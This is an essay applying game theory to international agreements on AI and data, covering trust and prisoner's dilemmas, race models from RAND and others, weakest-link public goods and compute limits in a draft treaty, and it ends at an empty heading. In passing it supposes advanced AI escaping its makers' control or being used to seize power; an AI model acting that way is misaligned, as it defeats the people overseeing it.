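# Why one defecting state can undermine international agreements on data and AI, and what nuclear arms control shows

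## The problem of shared restraint and the fear of being cheated

Under an international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) or the data that states collect, each member holds back from something it could do, on the understanding that the others will too. By late 2026 the United States and Chinese governments, the two that matter most to any such agreement on AI, were each presenting the other as the obstacle to making the technology safe.

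In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state-run Global Times, presented his remark alongside the view of Chinese experts that both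 sides of the American debate want to contain China. American officials also accused China of extracting capabilities from American models, and Chinese officials accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

In November, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. But IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders the United States would oppose anything that would "control and stifle" the technology. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

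These statements express two motives. Johnson worries about what happens to a country that stops while its rival carries on. Trump's line that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Castillo and Chan quote, is about the benefits of winning. A government that only feared falling behind would sign an agreement it could trust, but one that wanted to win might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. Speeches are poor evidence of which motive dominates, because a politician who wants to win has good reason to talk about the danger of losing.

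The problem of shared restraint is much older than AI. A state shows restraint when it holds back from data collection or AI development that it could carry out. It defects when it breaks an agreement's limits, openly or in secret, or races while others hold back. All states may prefer that everyone show restraint, but each may still defect because it expects the others to.

### Two games that look alike

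Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps separate the fear of being cheated from the hope of gaining an advantage. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. For most purposes only the order of these numbers matters, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cautions about its own payoff table. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Such an outcome can be stable even if it is bad for everyone. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, written for students of international relations, explains that it is stable because each side is already making its best response to the other.

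Take two states, A and B. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Trust dilemma | B shows restraint | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects restraint from B, restraint earns A 10 and defection only 2. If A expects B to defect, restraint earns 0 and defection 1. So A does best by matching whatever B does, and the same goes for B. The game has two Nash equilibria, joint restraint and joint defection, and both states prefer joint restraint. The numbers come from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper against an American race to build the most advanced AI. (Their own printing swaps the two mixed cells, which fits their description only if the column player's number comes first.)

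The trust dilemma is also called the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others get nothing. The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why any hunter would fear that another might give up the stag when he too prefers it. The other man might not understand the situation, might chase a rabbit on impulse, or might suspect that a third hunter will leave. Voicing the suspicion makes things worse, because a hunter who hears that his companions doubt him has a new reason to doubt them.

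Now change one number. Let a state that cheats a restrained partner earn 12 instead of 2.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B shows restraint | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A defects** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B defects, A still does better by defecting, getting 1 instead of 0. But if B shows restraint, A now does better by defecting too, getting 12 instead of 10. Each state does better by defecting whatever the other does, so joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both states would prefer the 10 each they would get from joint restraint. The two games differ only in whether a state gains by cheating a restrained partner. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) attributes defection to fear in the stag hunt, and to both fear and greed in the prisoner's dilemma.

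The difference matters for policy because reassurance can solve a trust dilemma. If each state can see that the other is keeping the agreement, neither has a reason to break it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same knowledge doesn't help and may even hurt, because a state that knows its partner is cooperating can gain by defecting. An agreement then needs something to change the payoffs, such as a penalty or the prospect of losing future cooperation.

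Fear alone can still do great damage. Katzke and Futerman give an example. Suppose American leaders think they could build an AI far beyond human ability with a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, but that if they hold back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds one, which they would consider as bad as losing control. They would choose to build, even though nobody in the example wants to dominate anyone. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent would reverse their decision.

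In the trust dilemma above, let *p* be the probability that B shows restraint. Restraint earns A an average of 10*p*, and defection earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice for A once *p* exceeds about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman similarly reason that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still support an agreement, because joint restraint is worth so much more than a race. But the threshold also depends on how badly a cheated state fares, and a payoff of 0 is mild for a state at the mercy of its rival. If that payoff is −100 instead, A needs to be about 93 per cent sure that B will show restraint. If a joint race is also a catastrophe, with −90 for both states in the bottom right cell, the threshold falls to about 56 per cent. Much of the argument over AI agreements is about how much worse it is for a state to lose a race than to be in one.

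There is disagreement over which game describes AI. *Against racing to AGI* presents the prisoner's dilemma as central to the case for racing, and rejects it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would risk war, loss of control of the AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so a state that was confident its rival would hold back would not want to race. This holds only for governments that believe in those dangers. A government that expects to control what it builds, and to benefit from being the only one to have it, would see its payoffs as those in the second table.

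Jervis also describes the case where both sides rank joint defection last, below even being cheated. The game then becomes Chicken, in which a player who expects the other to defect does best to give way, so each side tries to convince the other that it will stand firm. Nuclear deterrence under mutually assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, somewhat resembles Chicken.

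### The security dilemma

Jervis argues more broadly that states can end up in joint defection without any of them intending harm. In his account, the security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening law-abiding neighbors, but Britain before the First World War needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a fleet, the British saw a weapon aimed at them. Jervis writes that they were half right but overlooked what the Germans knew well, that German colonies and trade were already hostages to the British fleet. With no world government to enforce promises, each side takes the other's precautions as evidence of a threat. Katzke and Futerman see the same mechanism in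 AI, where a project that its American builders thought of as protecting democracy could look to China and Russia like a threat to the nuclear forces that keep them safe.

Leaders who do not understand the security dilemma tend to treat a rival's alarm as an admission of hostile intent. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation which felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues. British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s when, anxious not to repeat 1914, they treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances. The security dilemma explains how well-meaning states can end up in a race, but it does not show that a particular rival means well.

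Jervis also reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It covers what would follow if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, and it recommends building. It leaves out the case in which neither builds. A claim that the winner in AI takes everything also leaves out the case in which neither side builds.

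### Staying out, cheating and leaving

"The other side won't keep to it" can mean three things, and the remedies differ.

A state that never joins an agreement breaks no promise, and the agreement's inspectors have no right to enter its territory. The members know from the start that it isn't bound, so they don't have to guess whether it is acting in good faith. They have to decide whether they can tolerate what it might do and, if not, whether to offer it incentives to join, obstruct it or give up their own restraint. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, took the hardest line. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he argued that if a country outside a moratorium builds a large cluster of AI chips, other countries should be willing to destroy the cluster from the air.

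A member may cheat in secret, leaving the others to guess whether it is complying. Verification, the means by which states check that others are keeping an agreement, is useful in this case. Early detection matters more than perfect detection. The detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery, has to be shorter than the time the cheater needs to secure a first-mover advantage, which is whatever a state gains by reaching a capability before its rival. A violation that inspectors find after two years does no harm if the cheater needed ten years to secure that advantage, but they have found it too late if the cheater needed only one.

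A member may also leave openly, and no inspector can prevent this. Jervis observes that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, because minds change and new people take office, and that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a peaceful state will stay peaceful. Inspection can give warning, which is useful if the remaining members can use the time to catch up.

People often confuse the fear that a rival will cheat on a treaty with the expectation that it will never sign, or will sign and withdraw in five years. If an official opposes a treaty because a rival would cheat, better verification might answer the objection. More inspection won't help if the official actually expects the rival to stay out or leave.

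In all three cases, it helps if a state can withstand being cheated. Jervis argues that such states need not defect out of fear that others will, and can wait to see what the others do. This was the central issue in the American debate over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates held that if the Russians built the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Disagreements about AI agreements often come down to the same judgement about how wide the margin of safety is.

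### Why data and AI may differ

The margin probably differs between data and AI. Limits on AI development usually concern compute, the specialised chips and processing power used to train and run AI models, and are usually aimed at systems that do not yet exist or are only beginning to emerge. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans at most or all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. The second term is ambiguous in 2026 because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An official statement about "super intelligence" may therefore concern an ordinary targeting program.

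The fear of coming second is strongest with superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman note that a state might profit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, in which case arriving first would matter less. They argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities improved very quickly and undermined other states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the improvement were gradual, rivals could keep pace.

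To judge whether states can check a limit, Katzke and Futerman borrow two tests from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe: how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is woven into a country's economy and armed forces. AI in general fails both, and Katzke and Futerman think a treaty covering all of it would be unworkable. They are more hopeful about a ban on building superintelligence, because building it would need enormous data centres that other states could observe from outside. They concede this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or use far less compute.

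Data collection looks hard to limit by either test. The same records serve advertisers, hospitals and intelligence services, and copying them leaves the originals in place. Governments may not even share a wish for restraint. At the November summit, Xi urged Asia-Pacific economies to improve the flow of data across borders. But a state that collects more than it promised probably gains its advantage gradually. Jervis thought states could cooperate more easily when they can divide one large bargain into many small ones, because each side sees how the other behaves before much is at stake. Cheating on data may therefore be harder to detect than a secret bid for superintelligence, but easier to survive because other states would have more time to respond.

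### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on when fear of defection would defeat an agreement. Formal models show what follows from a given set of payoffs, but researchers have to supply the payoffs. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* makes an old objection to the two games, that they are usually inadequate models of why states fail to cooperate, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements with no authority above them. In laboratory experiments and war games, people choose whether to cooperate, and surveys ask people what they would do, but a country's survival is never at stake. The nuclear and arms control record involves real governments and real stakes, but the weapons differ from AI in ways that may matter. How states have acted on data and AI is more directly relevant, but the record on AI is short. Research on verification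 addresses the narrower question of whether anyone could detect a violation in time to act.

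## Models with two states and when racing beats restraint

The trust dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in what a state gains by racing against a rival that holds back. Several researchers have tried to work out that gain from quantities people can debate, such as the value of coming first and the danger of rushing.

### Weighing the prize against the risk

The simplest of these models comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of AGI development and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff *A*, and the other gets a payoff *B* from using the technology once it spreads. If both choose the same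 pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still finishes first with probability *x*, less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

In this model, restraint means building AGI more carefully. Neither country gives up AGI, so the model represents a speed limit rather than a ban.

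Suppose the rival holds back. A country that also holds back earns 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* on average, and one that races earns (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. The second exceeds the first when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left-hand side, or prize term, is the extra chance of winning that a country gets by racing, multiplied by how much better winning is than losing. Racing against a restrained rival is the better choice if the prize term is larger than the shared risk.

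If the rival races, racing earns 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* and holding back earns *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*. Both payoffs include *c* because holding back does not remove the danger the rival has created, so racing is better by the whole prize term. Both countries still prefer joint restraint to a joint race, because a joint race gives them the same even chances but subtracts *c* from the payoff. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if the inequality holds and a trust dilemma if it is reversed.

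Let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.25. The prize term is then 0.25 × 8, or 2.

| | Shared risk *c* = 1 | Shared risk *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 6 each | 6 each |
| **One races** | 7 for the racer, 3 for the other | 5 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| **Both race** | 5 each | 3 each |

When *c* is 1, a country facing a restrained rival gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. When *c* is 3, it gets 5 by racing and still 6 by holding back, so joint restraint becomes a Nash equilibrium. Joint racing is still an equilibrium too, because a country that holds back while its rival races gets 1 instead of 3.

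The model also shows how sure a country must be that its rival will hold back before restraint is the better choice. Racing always brings the prize term, but it adds the cost *c* only if the rival would otherwise have held back. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is better when *p* × *c* is larger than the prize term. With a prize term of 2 and *c* at 3, a country must be more than about 67 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. With *c* at 10, it must be more than 20 per cent sure. With *c* at 1, racing is better even if the rival is certain to hold back.

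### If a second racer adds to the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that one racer creates the full risk and that a second adds no more. They list this assumption among the model's limitations, and changing it can produce a completely different game.

Let *c*₁ be the shared cost when one country races and *c*₂ the cost when both do. A country whose rival holds back still compares the prize term with *c*₁, but a country whose rival is racing now compares it with *c*₂ − *c*₁, the cost it would add by joining in. Suppose the prize term is still 2 and *c*₁ is still 3. If two racers create a cost of 4, the second adds only 1 and the game is still a trust dilemma. If they create a cost of 6, a joint race leaves each country with 0, while a country that holds back as its rival races gets 1. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither country needs to trust the other.

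When *c*₁ is 1 and *c*₂ is 4, the game becomes Chicken. A country gets 7 by racing against a restrained rival, but if the rival races, it gets 3 by giving way and only 2 by racing too. Abraham and colleagues dismiss Chicken as unrealistic for AGI because their version would require the cost of racing to be negative. In this model, the cost can be positive as long as a second racer adds enough danger.

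How much more dangerous two racers are than one depends on how the race causes harm. If the first AI to arrive determines the outcome, a second racer adds danger mainly by frightening the first into cutting corners. It adds more danger if the loser's AI could also escape control, or if a close race could lead to war.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related result for competing firms. In its basic version, a firm that stops racing escapes the risk, and greater risk shortens the race. In an extension where the risk persists after a firm stops, firms hold back only if the risk is growing. A severe but constant risk cannot stop the race, and raising the risk equally at every stage prolongs it, because firms already in great danger have less of a future to protect.

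### Cutting corners and knowing too much

States that race also choose how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models only this choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster gives every team 0, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

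Greater enmity makes disaster more likely, and so, in most cases, do extra teams. The surprise is what happens when the teams know more. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **µ = 2, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **µ = 2, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
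| **µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a small cut in safety adds only a small chance of winning. In the first row, it is never worth the risk. When every team knows every capability, the leader chooses its level of safety based on its lead over the runner-up. With enmity at 1, a leader that is ahead by 1 or more takes full precautions. A leader that is ahead by only 0.2 has to lower its safety to 0.2 to be sure of winning, which creates an 80 per cent chance of disaster. On average, knowing every capability makes disaster more likely, because the risks taken by leaders with small leads outweigh the precautions taken by those with large ones.

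The bottom row is an exception to the general pattern. When enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own, though they are safest knowing no one's. Adding teams can also outweigh the safety gained from ignorance. With five teams instead of two, the chances in the top row become 60, 67 and 67 per cent.

This result complicates the case for using inspectors to reassure rivals. Inspectors need to find out whether a state is racing, but a visit to a data centre might also reveal how close the racers are, which is the harmful knowledge in this model. However, the teams in the model cannot decide not to race, so the result does not show that transparency would hurt states that are still deciding whether to start.

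The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She sees the main danger in a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states may misjudge what their rivals can do, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Her view and that of Armstrong and colleagues could both be right, because they concern different disasters. Openness might prevent a war caused by misjudgement but still encourage two evenly matched developers to skip safety tests. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that the speed of the competition is itself dangerous because it makes companies and countries cut corners.

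### The argument that the race is a trust dilemma

Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the risk as independent, but Katzke and Futerman argue that for superintelligence the two rise together. They start from the belief, held by advocates of an American race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and work out what else that would imply.

A system able to overpower the armed forces of the great powers would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. The rapid improvement that a decisive advantage requires would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, could use it to seize power at home.

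Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid that risk, and find none of them reassuring. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but that would be hard with a project of that size. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety. China would have less reason to attack if it could steal the research, but then America's lead would be worth less.

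In the terms of the RAND model, this is a claim that *c* grows at least as fast as the prize term. Raising *A* from 10 to 100 in the example above increases the prize term from 2 to 24.5, so joint restraint becomes an equilibrium only if the shared risk exceeds 24.5. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think the shared risk would grow, but they do not measure how much.

They also assume that states want above all to survive, and do not seek to expand or dominate. The assumption comes from the racing argument, whose advocates say that America must win to be safe, so it is fair to use it against them. But it leaves most greedy motives out of the game.

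A 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a threshold for joint restraint. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets 0. A state that builds it gains *W* if it keeps control, but with probability *q* it loses control and everyone loses *D*. A state that builds alone therefore expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). Joint restraint is an equilibrium once the chance of losing control passes 10 per cent if that outcome is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 50 per cent if it is only as bad as winning is good.

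That formula does not include how badly the loser fares, and the essay concludes that fear of losing can never turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, but the loser's fate still determines how much trust a state needs. Let *W* be 10, *D* be 90 and *q* be 15 per cent. If the harm to a state from losing to a rival is 10, it should hold back when it is at least 63 per cent sure that the rival will. If the harm is 50, it needs to be 84 per cent sure. An agreement that is possible in theory may therefore require more trust than either government has.

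*Against racing to AGI* also ends with a trust dilemma, because it raises the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5 to allow for deterrence and the benefits of cooperation. The reasons for the change are sensible, but someone who doubted them could set the value back to 3.

### The argument for racing

Opponents of a pause have a good reply, and several of its strongest versions do not assume that anyone is careless about safety. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that governments which took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. He concluded that any treaty would be unstable because it would be too easy to break out of. The essay also quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without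 firing them, and can fire back if attacked. Ash argues that building AGI and firing it are the same act, and that the side that held back has nothing to retaliate with.

The RAND model shows how strong this case can be. Suppose the winner takes everything, so that *A* is 100 and *B* is 0, and a country that holds back alone has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Suppose also that racing carries a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe twice as bad as winning is good, which makes *c* 10. Joint restraint is then worth 50 to each country and a joint race 40 to each, while a lone racer gets 80 and its rival 0. Racing is better whatever the other country does. It gains a country 40 if its rival races and 30 if its rival holds back, even with perfect inspection. At the same 5 per cent risk, joint restraint would be an equilibrium only if the catastrophe were more than eight times as bad as winning is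 good.

According to the essay, if the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing and the danger is small enough, both states prefer a race to a joint pause, so a treaty requiring restraint would not give them an outcome they prefer.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe would not deter racers. In Tan's model, two rivals decide when to deploy AGI. Uncertainty about a costly and irreversible step is normally a reason to wait. But if the rival's AGI goes wrong, the state that waited suffers just as much as the one that deployed, so the harm cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rational states deploy although they expect a net loss. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because it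 lowers the expected value of deployment without making states any slower to deploy. Tan also expects that smaller disasters along the way would not stop the race.

The same cancellation occurs in the RAND model, but only when the rival is already racing. According to Tan, the models differ because Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, while Tan studies a race under way, in which each side assumes the other is accelerating. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a rival could still stop and be seen to stop. If it could, the catastrophe would again matter to a state's decision, because holding back would avoid it.

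Tan's result also requires that the state's own racing add nothing to the danger and that second place be worth almost nothing. Tan proposes to change the second condition by making the winner share the prize. In the first RAND example, raising the second mover's payoff from 2 to 8 cuts the prize term from 2 to 0.5, and a shared risk of 1 is then enough to make joint restraint an equilibrium. The winner can promise to share, but it is hard to see who would hold a state with a decisive military advantage to that promise.

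A state can also try to slow its rival down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China. It finds that economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but that in a single round the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. In this equilibrium, the states carry out the sabotage that they would threaten under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence meant to prevent a bid for dominance. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation might appear only when Root includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

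The case for racing is weakest in its assumption about how much the winner would gain. James Fearon, a political scientist in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would let any state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, so even a state with a huge lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence, which it might do badly or at too high a cost. If they are right, *A* − *B* is much smaller than in a race where the winner takes everything, and states would be less tempted to race, whatever the level of risk.

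### What states believe

Nobody has observed a race to AGI from start to finish, so researchers have to estimate the payoffs in their models, including the value of winning and the harm a disaster would cause. Governments also have to guess at these payoffs, and they act on their own guesses rather than the researchers' estimates.

Those guesses may differ, although the RAND model assumes they are the same. In the first example, where the prize term is 2, one government might put the shared risk at 3 and the other at 1. The first would hold back if its rival did, but the second would race whatever the first did. If the first government knows this, it races too, because holding back alone would give it a payoff of 1 instead of 3. One government's low estimate of the risk is enough to produce a race, even if the other's higher estimate is right.

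Unequal capabilities also affect whether states race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let one state be ahead of the other and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level and do not fear catastrophe enough, both race. When both consider catastrophe bad enough, both pause. Between these extremes, there can be a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause because it expects to win anyway while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause easier to sustain, since neither side can be confident that racing would succeed.

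Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, and cite open letters, expert statements and opinion polls as signs that people are more worried about losing control of AI. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised one of the letters. A worried public may eventually change what governments think, but the model depends on what the leaders of two states believe, and a poll of Americans is weak evidence of that.

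Karl Mueller, also writing in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, applies the point to war, arguing that a state might attack a rival's AI project because it fears a disarming first strike that is technically impossible. Beliefs also seem to shape policy advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which the participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response.

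Beliefs about the rival's rationality also matter. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two governments that had each shown they were rational could trust one another without much inspection, because neither would have a reason to defect. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, firms that doubt their rivals' rationality may race to ruin in every equilibrium, even if all the firms are rational.

A model can show which disagreements affect the decision. Suppose the prize term is 2, and one official puts the shared risk at 3 while another puts it at 30. Both should want an agreement, but the first would demand 67 per cent assurance that the other side was keeping it, and the second about 7 per cent. A third official, who puts the risk at 1, is much closer to the first official's estimate than the second is, but would break the agreement even if certain that the other side was keeping it.

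## Why one state outside an agreement can undo it

The models so far have involved two states. The United States and China lead in AI, but other countries also have chips, researchers and data, and an agreement between the two leaders would have to survive whatever the others did. The US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but the rest of the world carried on, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

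### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Public goods, which people enjoy whether or not they helped to provide them, pose a similar problem. Economists usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts. In his example, the citizens of a low-lying island each build a dike on their own land, and the sea floods the island if the weakest dike breaks. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. If three people contribute 2, 5 and 9, the community gets 16 under the sum rule, 2 under weakest-link and 9 under best-shot.

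The rule affects how tempting it is to leave the work to others. Under the weakest-link rule, an islander can't make up for a neighbour's weak dike by strengthening his own, and if he neglects his own, he floods himself along with everyone else. Under the best-shot rule, each person can hope that somebody else will make the effort. Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply weakest-link goods less, and best-shot goods more, than goods that follow the sum rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in the laboratory.

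A ban on a dangerous technology resembles the island's dikes, because it protects everyone only as well as the least restrained state allows. But the temptation to break a ban can be greater, because a state that does so may gain a technology that everyone else has given up, while an islander who neglects his dike saves only some labour. The economist Scott Barrett puts such cases in a separate category, mutual restraint, in which countries provide the good by not doing something. His examples, in a table reproduced by the research group AI Impacts (2016), include the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on nuclear testing. Mutual restraint needs no financing, but it is hard to enforce.

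A ban on superintelligence fits this category well, because a single violator could expose every other state to domination or loss of control over the AI. Scher and colleagues contrast such a ban with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without signing, and North Korea did so after leaving, yet the treaty survives. Scher and colleagues do not think the world could risk even one such exception with superintelligence. Their view depends on how dangerous the first system would be. If its owner kept control but could not disarm a nuclear power, other states might be able to tolerate a lone violator.

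Limits on military AI are a mixed case. An autonomous drone threatens only the countries it can reach, so two neighbours could benefit from a limit even if a distant state ignored it. A rule that keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions is closer to mutual restraint, because a malfunction in one country could start a war that harms everyone.

Limits on data collection mostly follow the sum rule. If nine out of ten governments stop buying their citizens' location records, most people gain some privacy whatever the tenth does. But the weakest-link rule applies to an individual set of records. If ten governments hold copies, the records are only as safe as the least careful government keeps them.

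### How many states, and which ones

Suppose one violator is enough to defeat an agreement, and each capable state independently complies with probability 0.98. The chance that all *n* states comply is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one defection is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Capable states | Chance that at least one defects | Chance that all of a given state's partners comply |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 4% | 98% |
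| **10** | 18% | 83% |
| **30** | 45% | 56% |

The last column shows why the number of partners matters even to a state that wants the agreement to work. In one of the RAND examples, a state must be more than 67 per cent sure that all its partners will comply before it will keep the agreement. With that threshold and the same trust in each partner, it would keep an agreement with nine partners but break one with 29. To keep the larger agreement, it would need to be about 98.6 per cent sure of each partner.

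The calculation assumes that states decide separately, but the same event could tempt many of them at once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a discovery that makes superintelligence much cheaper to build. Each of 30 states defects with probability 11 per cent if the discovery happens and 1 per cent if it doesn't, so each still has a 98 per cent chance of complying overall. The chance of at least one defection falls from 45 to 33 per cent, because defections tend to happen together. But if the discovery happens, at least one defection is almost certain, and on average more than three states defect.

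The calculation also assumes that every state could build the technology. If only three of the 30 had the necessary compute and expertise, the chance that at least one of them would defect would be 6 per cent, and the choices of the other 27 would hardly matter. However, the states most able to build superintelligence may also be the most tempted to defect. If each of those three complied with probability 0.9, the chance of a defection would be 27 per cent, higher than for ten states that each complied with probability 0.98.

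The main reason to think that only a few states could undo an agreement is the amount of compute that training requires. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. By their estimate, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach that limit in under three hours and 1,000 in 12 days, but 16 would take two years. A government with a few dozen chips could therefore leave the agreement without bringing superintelligence much closer.

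A state outside the agreement would also struggle to obtain more chips. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement, American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is developing its own supply chain, which is one reason the agreement would need China as a member.

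This protection could weaken. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, four years from now a state could do with 100 chips what would take 8,100 of the same chips today. They also think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. For these reasons, the draft restricts research on better training methods as well as the use of chips.

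### How members come to leave

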